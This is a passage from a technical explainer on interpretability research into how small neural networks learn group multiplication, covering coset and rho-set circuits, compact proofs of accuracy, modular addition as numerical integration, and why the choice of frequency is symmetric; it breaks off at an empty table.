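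S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, few enough to test every subgroup on every neuron. Over 99.2% of the neurons had a C_H below 1 for at least one subgroup, and the vast majority of these had one below 10⁻⁶. The pattern forms during training. One neuron's C_H for the cosets of F₂₀ fell from 2.96 after 100,000 steps to less than 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. In the researchers' example plot of a whole network, the median C_H across neurons drops from about 1 to almost zero as the loss on held-out pairs becomes small.

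They then deleted the neurons that follow cosets least closely. Removing those with a concentration of 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and accuracy in the other two fell to 99% and 98%. With the threshold at 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three quarters of the networks still had an accuracy of 100%. At 10⁻⁷ many networks failed, but the median network still had an accuracy of 100% after losing 42 neurons. In most networks, then, the neurons that match cosets almost exactly are enough for the task. These deletions do not test how the network combines the neurons' outputs.

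### Interventions and a control experiment

Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that should either break the coset circuit or leave it intact. In reply, Wu and colleagues applied the same changes to 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. These networks can't be using cosets, because 53 is prime and the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. Every function is constant on the cosets of {0}, and only a constant function is constant on the whole group, so neither subgroup helps explain the weights.

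| change | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | mod 53: accuracy | mod 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse the right sign only | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
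| add noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| add noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| add noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| add noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The first number after N is the mean of the noise. Wu and colleagues print the last row's noise as N(1, −1), presumably by mistake. The networks for addition start from a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps. Otherwise, each change has much the same effect in both groups.

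Swapping the left and right embeddings was meant to test whether they contain different information, namely membership of right cosets and of left cosets. The swap reduces the S₅ networks to chance accuracy, but this should happen with any algorithm in a group where order matters. It happens even for addition, where order doesn't matter, because the two halves of the next layer then receive embeddings they were not trained to use.

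The sign changes were meant to test whether the network depends on the two inputs cancelling. If both inputs change sign, a sum of zero remains zero, and each neuron takes the role of its mirror image. If only one changes sign, inputs that used to cancel now reinforce each other. The right answer then tends to lose the most points, which explains why accuracy is 0% rather than the 0.8% expected from guessing. However, the GCR algorithm predicts the same three results. Changing the sign of one input turns ρ(a)ρ(b) into −ρ(ab), so the right answer gets the lowest score, while changing both leaves the product unchanged.

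Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value to test whether ReLU only hinders the circuit. With the absolute value, a single neuron would give zero only when ab lies in its coset, so it would not need a mirror image. The loss did fall, by a factor of about five million, which they considered strange and not predicted by GCR. Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2, and in their description of the network the u/2 parts cancel when the output weights add up the neurons. The scores then come entirely from |u|/2, so using |u| doubles them, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers almost everything correctly. The size of the fall fits this explanation. Doubling the scores should roughly square the loss and divide it by the number of close competitors. Squaring the original loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹², and with ten close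 competitors the new loss would be 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, about five million times smaller than the original.

The noise was meant to test whether zero is the threshold that matters. If it is, noise that pushes the sums up should do more harm than noise that pushes them down, because it activates neurons that should output zero. Upward noise does more harm in both groups.

Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions of this kind can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. Their control does not affect the measurements of C_H, which no network for addition modulo a prime could reproduce, and they found coset concentration in all the S₅ networks they examined. The control also points to a limit of the coset account. For addition modulo 6, the cosets of {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} would together identify the answer, but addition modulo 113 has no subgroups besides {0}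 and the whole group, so exact cosets cannot explain how a network computes it. Later work has proposed approximate cosets for such groups.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, included controls in their interventions on the same S₅ task. When they restricted the embeddings to the 16 dimensions of a faithful four-dimensional irrep throughout training, the median time to reach 95% test accuracy fell from 64,050 steps to 150. A network restricted to a random subspace of the same size never fitted its training pairs. Just rotating the starting weights towards the irrep's subspace also shortened the delay, while rotating them equally far towards a random subspace had no effect.

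Jeong and colleagues also removed every faithful irrep, leaving only the trivial and sign irreps. The networks never generalised, and when the same restriction applied to the output weights, all ten seeds got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. Any network would fail here, whether it used cosets or matrices, because all permutations of the same sign now have the same embedding, so no network of any depth can get more than one pair in 60 right over the whole table. In the unrestricted runs, all twenty networks converged on the irrep that the coset circuit uses. These experiments show that this particular subspace matters, which the 2024 interventions could not show, but they don't establish what the network computes inside it, since the GCR algorithm uses the same subspace.

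### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues looked for stored matrices in the input and output weights and found none except for the sign irrep. This result is hard to weigh, because the lookup table that Chughtai and colleagues describe consists of weights that are combinations of the entries of ρ, and a coset neuron also has such weights. Any function that depends only on which object a sends to place 1, and whose values average to zero, lies entirely in the standard irrep. The left inputs in the example (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4) meet both conditions, so the neuron counts as purely standard under the Fourier transform and as a pure coset neuron under C_H.

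The reverse does not hold. Most combinations of the 16 matrix entries are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup except {e}. Wu and colleagues give the standard character as an example. It reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it cannot be constant on any larger set that contains the identity. The best argument against GCR as a complete description is that it gives no reason to expect almost all neurons to avoid such combinations and take only a few values.

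The output weights of neurons that test for the same coset have an average correlation of 0.814. For neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate, such as H₁ and H₂, the average is −0.002, even though these neurons often share an irrep. Stander and colleagues infer that the networks group neurons by coset and not by irrep. The high correlation supports this inference, but the near-zero correlation is not evidence against GCR, because unrelated directions within a 16-dimensional space also have an average correlation of zero.

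Their argument from counting is weaker. S₅ has 156 subgroups but seven irreps, and S₁₂ has about 10.6 billion subgroups but 77 irreps, so subgroups and irreps cannot match one to one. But a coset circuit uses all the conjugates of a subgroup together, and S₅ has only 19 subgroups if conjugates count as one. That is still more than seven, so the two explanations are not equivalent, but the count doesn't show which is right. The researchers add that neurons for the ten-element symmetry group of a pentagon concentrate on one five-dimensional irrep in some runs and on the other in different runs. They regard these as the same circuit, while under GCR they would be two. A defender of GCR could answer that the two versions contribute different characters to the scores.

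Chughtai and colleagues' evidence included the correlation between the scores and the characters, and coset tests would produce this correlation without any matrix product. Suppose that a network scores each candidate c by the number of the 25 cosets that contain both c and ab. This is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, which is also the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. The standard character is that number minus 1, so

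number of shared cosets = χ_standard(abc⁻¹) + 1.

Such a network's scores would match the standard character exactly, apart from the constant. Real coset neurons respond with different strengths to different wrong combinations (2, 4, 6 or 8 in the example), so their scores need not match it exactly. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version for subgroups whose cosets involve only the trivial irrep and one other.

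The ablations in favour of GCR are ambiguous in the same way. Whether ab sends 5 to 1 is a function of ab that lies in the trivial and standard irreps, so deleting the standard ρ(ab) directions from the activations would also disable coset tests.

A coset neuron also accounts for the small ρ(ab) part of the standard neurons' activations, which GCR does not explain. One can calculate the shares exactly for the example neuron above.

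| part of the activation | Chughtai and colleagues, measured | example coset neuron, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| ρ(b) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| ρ(ab) | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The calculation averages the output over all pairs with the same a, the same b or the same ab. For instance, the average output is 0 if ab sends 5 to 1, and 2 otherwise. Input values with a different spacing would give different shares, so the close agreement is suggestive but not conclusive. The calculation does show that one addition and one ReLU can produce a ρ(ab) part of about the right size.

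The coset account also has gaps, which Wu and colleagues list. Many choices of left and right inputs sum to zero whenever ab lies in the coset. A choice whose sum is also close to zero for many other pairs is useless as a test for the coset, and the account does not explain why training avoids such choices. It requires only that the output weights be lower inside the coset than outside, so it does not determine most of their values. It also leaves out the constants that the network adds to the scores, although these are large in practice.

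Cosets also do not explain why each neuron has only one irrep. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can spread over several irreps. For example, when the subgroup is the pentagon's symmetry group, the function that equals 1 on the subgroup and 0 elsewhere has, apart from its constant part, equal shares in the two five-dimensional irreps and a small share in the sign irrep. In the trained neurons, the values on the different cosets combine so that all irreps but one cancel. Stander and colleagues observed this but could not explain it. The single-irrep theorem by He and colleagues now explains it for networks that square their inputs, but does not mention cosets. Wu and colleagues' account starts from neurons that are constant on cosets and have only one irrep.

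## Proofs of accuracy and the account that joins irreps to cosets

The matrix and coset accounts describe single neurons well but don't explain how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues explained this for about half of the networks they trained on S₅. They found that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices of the irrep only permute. This structure makes it possible to analyze the ReLU step exactly and to prove a network's accuracy in less time than trying every input.

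### Vectors that the matrices permute

A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that every matrix of an irrep ρ maps onto itself. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for S₃, since every rotation and reflection permutes them.

Any vector belongs to some ρ-set, because its images under a finite group form one, but these sets vary in size. In the plane of the triangle, a vector in general position has six different images, but a corner has only three, because one reflection leaves it in place. The elements that leave a vector in place form a subgroup called its stabiliser, and the number of images is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabiliser. For the standard irrep of S₅, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The stabiliser of the i-th vector is Hᵢ, the subgroup of permutations that leave object i in place. The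 researchers also recovered a tetrahedron from the weights of a network for S₄ and an icosahedron from one for A₅.

The letters a and b are needed for vectors from here on, so x and y are the inputs and z is the candidate answer. Take two vectors b and b′ from a ρ-set, and a third vector a that need not belong to it. Up to scale, a neuron then has the weights

l(x) = b·ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′.

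A ρ-set circuit has one such neuron for every pair (b, b′), including pairs with b = b′, and all its neurons have the same a. So the five vectors of the standard irrep give 25 neurons. In trained networks, several neurons often share a pair, but their combined strength is the same for every pair.

The coset neuron described earlier, which tests whether xy sends object 5 to place 1, has this form. Its pair is (b₁, b₅), and the vector a has dot products 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 with the five vectors. The left input is a·ρ(x⁻¹)b₁, which depends only on the object that x sends to place 1. The right input depends only on where y sends object 5. The formula also determines the output weights, which the coset account barely constrained. If the vectors have length 1, the weights are −1 for candidates that send 5 to 1 and +1/4 for all others.

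To find this structure, the researchers fitted three d × d matrices to each neuron, for its left, right and output weights. All three were close to rank one, and the output matrix was close to a positive multiple of the right matrix times the left one. Since then, He and colleagues have proved that training leads to both properties in networks that square their inputs. A rank-one matrix is determined by two vectors. The researchers compared neurons directly and found that one of these vectors was nearly the same for all neurons of an irrep. By clustering, they found that the other took only a few values, and they then checked that the matrices of the irrep permute these values.

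### Why the right answer gets the highest score

Adding up the neurons of a circuit gives

score(z | x,y) = −Σ b·ρ(z)b′ · ReLU(b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, b′). Now let v = ρ(x⁻¹)b and v′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices are rotations and reflections, so b·ρ(x)a equals v·a, and b·ρ(z)b′ equals v·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v′. As b runs through the ρ-set, v runs through the same set in a different order, and so does v′. The sum therefore becomes

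score(z | x,y) = −Σ v·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v′ · ReLU(a·(v − v′)).

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. For addition, it means the score depends only on z − x − y. For S₅, it reduces the 1,728,000 scores in the full table to 120 different numbers.

The same formula shows why the right answer scores well. When z = xy, the factor v·v′ is largest for terms with v = v′. These terms could lower the score the most, but they are zero because ReLU(a·(v − v′)) is zero. For a wrong answer, the matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) moves some vectors, so large factors can multiply ReLU values that may not be zero, lowering the score.

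In the case of S₃, the lead of the right answer has a simple form. Two different corners of the triangle have dot product −1/2, and a corner with itself has 1. If g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the right answer leads the wrong answer z by

(3/2) Σ_b ReLU(a·(gb − b)),

where gb is short for ρ(g)b. Suppose that a has length 1 and lies 15 degrees from corner 1, on the side of corner 2. Its dot products with the three corners are then 0.97, −0.26 and −0.71. If g is a swap, the sum is the difference between the dot products of the two corners that trade places. If g is a three-cycle, the sum is the difference between the largest and the smallest of them. The table compares this case with two other positions of a and with the lead that the triangle character would give.

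| g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | a 15° from corner 1 | a on corner 1 | a 30° from corner 1 | character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 3) | 0.67 | 0 | 1.30 | 2 |
| (1 2) | 1.84 | 2.25 | 1.30 | 2 |
| (1 3) | 2.51 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 2 |
| each three-cycle | 2.51 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 3 |

When the vector a lies on corner 1, corners 2 and 3 have the same dot product with it, so swapping them changes nothing and one wrong answer ties with the right one. The right answer's smallest lead over a wrong answer is greatest when a is 30 degrees from corner 1, where the three dot products are evenly spaced.

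For n evenly spaced vectors, the factor 3/2 becomes n/(n − 1), and the right answer scores higher than every other answer if a has a different dot product with each vector. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest score, possibly tied, whenever the permutations of the ρ-set contain only ρ and trivial irreps. In S₅ this covers the five vectors of the standard irrep and a set of six vectors for one of the five-dimensional irreps. They have no such proof for the larger ρ-sets of the other irreps.

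The circuit also works without the mirror-image neurons that the coset account requires. The t/2 part of ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2 cancels in the sum over all pairs, because the vectors of a ρ-set sum to a vector that every matrix of the irrep fixes, and the only such vector in a nontrivial irrep is zero.

The table also shows that the scores of one circuit are not characters. A character has the same value for all three swaps, but the circuit's scores for them differ. Depending on a, the triangle character explains 50% to 80% of the variance of the circuit's scores. For the five-vector circuit on S₅, the same calculation gives 25% to 57% for the standard character. This is probably why characters explained only 39% to 60% of the variance in three of the four S₅ networks that Chughtai and colleagues listed. A single five-vector circuit could not reach the 84.8% of their fourth network, but adding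 a sign circuit raises the share because its scores are themselves a character.

The sign irrep has its own, simpler circuit. Let s and t be the signs of x and y. Two neurons together compute |s − t|, which equals 1 − st, and their output weights are minus the sign of z, so they add sgn(z)·st − sgn(z) to the score of each candidate z. The first term is 1 for every candidate with the same sign as xy and −1 for the rest. The second term is unwanted, but it does not depend on the inputs, so the network can cancel it with the constants it adds to the scores. This explains the large constants that the coset account leaves out.

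### How ρ-sets relate to irreps and cosets

Wu and colleagues call a function f on the group a projected ρ-set if it has the form f(g) = a·ρ(g)b, where some element other than e fixes b. Every such function has the two properties that the earlier researchers observed. It is irrep-sparse, meaning it combines the matrix entries of a single irrep. It is also constant on the left cosets of b's stabiliser, because ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)b whenever h fixes b. If the group can carry any vector in a ρ-set to any other, the vectors have conjugate stabilisers, so the left and right inputs of a neuron follow cosets of conjugate subgroups.

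Neither irrep sparsity nor constancy on cosets implies the other, as two functions from the dispute over cosets show. The standard character of S₅ is irrep-sparse but not constant on cosets. The function that equals 1 for permutations sending 5 to 1, and 0 for the rest, is constant on cosets but mixes two irreps.

Wu and colleagues also state the converse, that a function with both properties must be a projected ρ-set. If this were always true, the two observations together would be equivalent to theirs. Their proof works if ρ occurs only once when the permutations of the cosets are split into irreps, but otherwise the converse can fail. One counterexample is the function that counts how many of the objects 4 and 5 a permutation leaves in place, minus 2/5. This function lies in the standard irrep and is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that permutes only 1, 2 and 3. But it is a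 sum of two projected ρ-sets, one for b₄ and one for b₅, and no single a and b can produce it. The exception matters little for the trained networks, because ρ occurs only once for A₅, Hᵢ and F₂₀, and the rank-one form of the neurons' matrices rules out such sums for any subgroup.

For the input weights of a single neuron, then, the ρ-set description adds nothing to the two earlier observations combined. What it adds is three facts about how weights depend on each other. A neuron's input weights determine its output weights, the neurons of a circuit share the same a, and every pair (b, b′) occurs with equal strength. The change of variables above needs all three facts, and neither earlier account contained them.

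### How a compact proof works

A list of regularities in a network's weights can miss something that affects its answers. Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into a compact proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they compared 102 ways of proving how accurately small transformers pick the largest of several numbers.

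The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. Running it on only some of them gives a baseline that requires no understanding of the network, as Gross told Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. If the network is perfectly accurate, running it on half of the inputs guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%, and running it on a third guarantees at least 33%. An explanation improves on this baseline if it leads to a higher guarantee in the same time. Only the time needed to check the proof counts, not the time people spend studying the network or a program spends searching for the ρ-sets.

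For the group networks, the checking program receives the weights and a description that assigns each neuron an irrep, a ρ-set and its vectors. It then takes four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the ρ-set formulas exactly. It also checks that the matrices really permute the listed vectors, that a is the same throughout each circuit and that all pairs have equal strength.
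2. It computes the lead of the right answer in the idealised network. By bi-equivariance this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so a single run of the network is enough.
3. For each pair (x, y), it computes an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, in the direction that would hurt the right answer.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these pairs correctly.

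A false description makes the guarantee weaker but never false, because either a check in the first step fails or the idealised network is far from the real one.

The third step must avoid checking every candidate for every pair of inputs, since that would take as long as running the network. A candidate's score is the sum over neurons of output weight times activation, and such a sum is never larger than the Euclidean length of the weight vector times that of the activation vector. The program can therefore measure, once for the whole network, how far any candidate's output weights deviate from the ideal. For each pair of inputs, it then needs only the lengths of the activation vector and of that vector's deviation from the ideal. With m neurons and |G| group elements, this takes on the order of m|G|² operations, while running the network on every pair takes on the order of m|G|³.

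*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies the philosophy of science to interpretability, treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. The tightness of the proof's guarantee measures accuracy, and the time the proof takes measures simplicity.

### The guarantees for networks on S₅

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with 128 neurons on S₅ and computed three guaranteed lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gave a mean bound of 100% and took 2.20 seconds. The proof from ρ-sets gave a mean bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds. A proof that they built from the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network.

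The mean guarantee was 50.4% because about half of the networks got a guarantee near 100% and the others got 0%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The baseline, running the network on individual pairs, covers about a third of them in 0.75 seconds and so guarantees 34%. The ρ-set proof does far better than this for the networks where it works and far worse for those where it fails. It also saves less time than the operation counts suggest. For S₅, m|G|³ is 120 times m|G|², but the proof was only three times faster when measured, because such counts ignore constant factors.

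A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence for the account in that network. It shows that the real weights are so close to the ρ-set formulas that the remaining differences leave the answer unchanged for almost every pair of inputs. Replacing all the weights with the idealised ones also lowered the loss in every network that fit the account, so the deviations from the formulas were noise that slightly hurt the network.

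By inspecting the weights, they found a departure from the ρ-set account in 45 networks. The mean guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%, which accounts for practically all of the overall mean, so the proofs gave almost nothing for the 45. These networks depart from the account in one of two ways:

- The vector a differs between neurons of the same irrep. After the change of variables, the expression inside ReLU then still depends on x and y, so bi-equivariance no longer follows. Such networks have a higher loss and larger weights than the rest, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. Their vectors a are still not arbitrary, since they all lie in one plane.
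- Some pairs (b, b′) have no neuron, so the sum is incomplete. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms.

Irreps with larger ρ-sets need many more neurons. The smallest complete circuit for the standard irrep of S₅ has 5² = 25 neurons, but the other four-dimensional irrep, whose smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, needs 100. This difference may also influence which irreps networks learn. Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group. One of the two departures occurred in 48% of the networks for S₄ and 78% of those for A₅. For A₅, the researchers doubled the number of neurons to 256 and reduced the weight decay, but this had little effect. They still obtained useful guarantees for some networks on both groups.

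All 100 networks for S₅, including the unexplained ones, have neurons that are irrep-sparse and constant on cosets. These two earlier observations therefore hold for more networks than the ρ-set circuit does, but they do not explain how the remaining networks get their answers. The researchers discovered this gap because their proofs failed.

### What a failed proof can mean

A guarantee of 0%, often called vacuous, is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it. The limit in the third step assumes that all the small errors in a network add up in the worst possible way. They mostly cancel, but it is difficult to prove this with little computation. Gross described the same problem to Filan for the transformers that pick the largest number. One matrix in these networks is nearly rank one, and replacing it with its rank-one part seems to improve the answers. But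 the remainder is not exactly zero, so a proof has to account for every effect it could have.

The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation is turned into a proof. The coset account does not specify most of the output weights, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about them. The right answer still had a positive lead in the resulting idealised networks, but these networks could be further from the real ones. The constants added to the scores increased this possible distance, and training networks without them did not help. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Their 0% guarantee therefore shows that the coset account is too incomplete for this proof, not that it is false.

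Compact proofs complement interventions, since the control experiment on addition modulo 53 had shown that a successful intervention only weakly supports an explanation. A proof can also succeed for one quantity and fail for another. The researchers tried to turn their accuracy guarantees into limits on the loss, which also reflects the network's confidence, but got no meaningful result.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

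For addition modulo a prime, the smallest ρ-set of a rotation irrep has as many vectors as the group has elements. A complete circuit modulo 59 would therefore need 59² = 3,481 neurons for a single frequency. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found a way to use far fewer. They trained transformers with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 59, and fixed the attention weights at 1/2 so that attention could not multiply anything.

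Let w = 2πk/59 for a key frequency k. Apart from its strength, a neuron of this frequency is described by a phase φ, which is the same for both inputs. Its input is

cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) = 2cos(w(x−y)/2) · cos(w(x+y)/2 + φ),

and its output weight for the candidate z is cos(wz + 2φ). The researchers had not expected the doubled phase, but in their main network it fits almost exactly. It is also what makes the algorithm work. If there were infinitely many neurons with phases spread evenly round the circle, the sum over neurons would be an integral. Leaving aside the factor 2cos(w(x−y)/2), which is the same for all neurons, one gets

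∫ ReLU(cos(w(x+y)/2 + φ)) · cos(wz + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(x+y−z)),

with φ running once round the circle. To see this, put θ = φ + w(x+y)/2. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ) and the second becomes cos(2θ − w(x+y−z)). The shift doesn't affect the limits of integration, because the function repeats after a full turn. What remains is cos(w(x+y−z)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ, which is 2/3.

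A real network has finitely many neurons, so it only approximates this integral. Each neuron contributes a rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width. At least for networks with constant attention, this explains what Nanda and colleagues' account left unexplained about the ReLU step.

The shift from φ to θ plays the same role as relabelling the vectors in the ρ-set circuit. Both move the dependence on the inputs out of the nonlinear step, because a sum over a symmetric set does not change when the group acts on the set. Gross said in the interview with Filan that this symmetry in the addition networks inspired the work on general groups. The doubled phase also led Wu and colleagues to guess the product relation between a neuron's three matrices.

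This algorithm sums over a single phase, while the ρ-set circuit sums over two vectors independently. The single sum takes less computation, but it leaves the factor |cos(w(x−y)/2)| in the score. Only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because a negative sign turns the curve by half a circle and leaves the integral unchanged. The score of one frequency therefore depends on x − y as well as on x + y − z, so it is not bi-equivariant. Modulo 59, the factor is 1 when x and y are equal and falls as low as 0.027 for other differences. The differences that give the lowest values vary with the frequency, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies.

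The networks also compensate within a single frequency. Most neurons contain a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, with its own fixed relation between phases. Yip and colleagues calculate that this wave adds a multiple of −cos(w(x−y))·cos(w(x+y−z)) to the score. The added term favours the right answer most strongly where the main term nearly vanishes. As a result, plain waves in x+y−z explain 98% of the variance of the main network's scores, while waves that include the factor |cos(w(x−y)/2)| explain only 86%.

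To test the account, the researchers proved upper bounds on the error of the numerical integration. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the error is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these bounds takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on any of the 3,481 input pairs.

| frequency | actual error | proved limit |
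|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The errors are relative to the size of the integral, so a limit below 100% provides some information. The proved limits are more than ten times the actual errors because the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers know no quick way to compute how much they cancel. These figures concern the ReLU layer's main waves and don't guarantee that the whole network answers correctly, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages for S₅.

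The pattern does not hold in every network. In 100 of 151 networks trained with different seeds, each neuron had the same main frequency in its inputs and outputs. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the actual integration errors were all below 10%. In these cases the median proved limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a limit that uses no information about the phases.

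Wu and colleagues suggest that numerical integration may also explain the S₅ networks with missing pairs, but they offer no proof. Their account is also incomplete for groups whose irreps are not all real. In initial experiments with such groups, the neurons' matrices had rank two or four instead of one. The researchers propose a ρ-set circuit with complex numbers for these groups but have not tested it with a proof.

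### Compact proofs for language models

In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activations of many layers at once as a sum of a few features from a large set. The proof treats the features separately as they pass from layer to layer, and adds an error term for their interactions in the nonlinear steps.

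The researchers tried this on small language models that write children's stories. The limits on the error were informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for a whole model. When the researchers trained a crosscoder to keep the error term small, they could also delete all but the strongest feature at each neuron and retain about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

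## Why the task leaves the choice of frequency open

Nanda and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 113 used different frequencies from run to run. A description of one network's circuit takes its frequencies as given. For example, the integration formula holds for both frequency 14 and frequency 15, so it cannot explain why a network uses one rather than the other. The multiplication table has symmetries that turn any frequency modulo 113 into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another.

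### Relabelling a trained network

An automorphism is a relabelling α of a group's elements that leaves the multiplication table unchanged, so that α(xy) = α(x)α(y) for all x and y. Doubling is an automorphism of Z₇ because no two numbers have the same double, and doubling every number in a true sum gives another true sum. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2.

Take any trained network and give each element x the weights that used to belong to α(x):

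l′ᵢ(x) = lᵢ(α(x)),  r′ᵢ(y) = rᵢ(α(y)),  u′ᵢ(z) = uᵢ(α(z)).

The new network has the old scores under new names:

score′(z | x,y) = score(α(z) | α(x),α(y)).

Since z = xy exactly when α(z) = α(x)α(y), the new network is correct on (x, y) exactly when the old one is correct on (α(x), α(y)). The two networks have the same accuracy and loss over the whole table. Relabelling only moves weights to other positions, so the sum of squared weights is also the same and weight decay penalises both networks equally.

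But the two networks can use different irreps. If l is a combination of the entries of ρ(x), then l′ is a combination of the entries of ρ(α(x)), and the map x ↦ ρ(α(x)) is also an irrep of the same dimension. Doubling modulo 7 turns a neuron with l(x) = cos(2πx/7) into one with l′(x) = cos(2π·2x/7), which has frequency 2. Doubling again gives frequency 4, which for real weights is the same as 3, and a third doubling returns to 1. The three frequencies therefore solve the task equally well, with weights of the same overall size.

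Any measure of simplicity that depends only on the multiplication table must give the same value to two irreps if an automorphism maps one to the other. Such a measure therefore can't explain why a network would choose frequency 1 over frequency 14 modulo 113. The wave for frequency 1 looks simpler because it rises and falls only once between 0 and 112, but it is smooth only when the numbers are in their usual order, and the network's input contains no such order.

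### From equal quality to equal probability

Training might still reach one of several equally good solutions far more often than the others. Four conditions together exclude this:

- Each group element has its own input unit and its own output unit.
- The distribution of the starting weights stays the same if one relabels the elements, as it does when every weight is an independent draw from one distribution.
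- Every selection of training pairs is as likely as its relabelled version. A random selection meets this condition, and so does the whole table.
- The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, treats all elements alike.

Suppose that a run starts from certain weights and training pairs and ends in a network N. Now relabel both the starting weights and the training pairs and run the training again. At the first step the loss is the same as before, and each element receives the update that its counterpart received in the original run. The new weights are therefore still the relabelled version of the old ones, and the same holds after every later step. The second run ends in the relabelled version of N. If its starting conditions were as likely as those of the first run, the two outcomes are equally likely, so for any set K of irreps

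P(the network uses K) = P(the network uses α(K)).

This derivation does not depend on ReLU, the number of layers or any particular circuit. It holds whether the network multiplies matrices, tests for cosets or does something else, so the disputes over the circuits do not affect it. It also covers Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where the relabeling applies to the 113 number symbols but not the equals sign.

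Chughtai and colleagues updated the weights with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages for each weight but applies the same formula to all of them. Each update used all the training pairs at once, so the order of the pairs had no effect. Their setup therefore meets the conditions if the training pairs were selected randomly and the starting weights have the same distribution for every element.

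They also remark that networks choose between valid solutions "somewhat arbitrarily" even when trained on identical data. If every seed uses the same training pairs, that selection can favour some frequencies, so the equation may not hold for those runs. It still holds on average over many selections.

The equation alone does not imply that the frequencies vary, because a network for addition modulo 7 that always used all three frequencies with equal strength would also satisfy it. To conclude that they vary, we also need the observation that trained networks use few frequencies. No multiplication other than by 1 or −1 maps a set of five frequencies modulo 113 to itself, so any network that uses five must have equally likely alternatives. The symmetry cannot explain why training ends with five frequencies instead of all 56.

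### Which irreps a relabelling can exchange

The automorphisms of Z_n are the multiplications by a number m that has no common factor with n, and they turn frequency k into mk. When n is prime, any nonzero frequency can be turned into any other this way. For instance, multiplying by 8 modulo 113 turns 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, up to sign. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network with the first set of frequencies, but training was exactly as likely to produce one with the second.

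Every set of five frequencies has 55 such alternatives. The 3,819,816 possible sets of five fall into 68,211 classes of 56. The symmetry does not relate sets in different classes, and these can differ in quality, so the task leaves each single frequency open but constrains the ratios between them. For example, with waves of equal height, the frequencies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give the right answer a lead of only 0.085, compared with 2.41 for the network's set.

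The table shows the classes that automorphisms form among the nontrivial irreps of several groups researchers have used. Irreps in the same class are equally likely under the four conditions.

| group | classes of nontrivial irreps |
|---|---|
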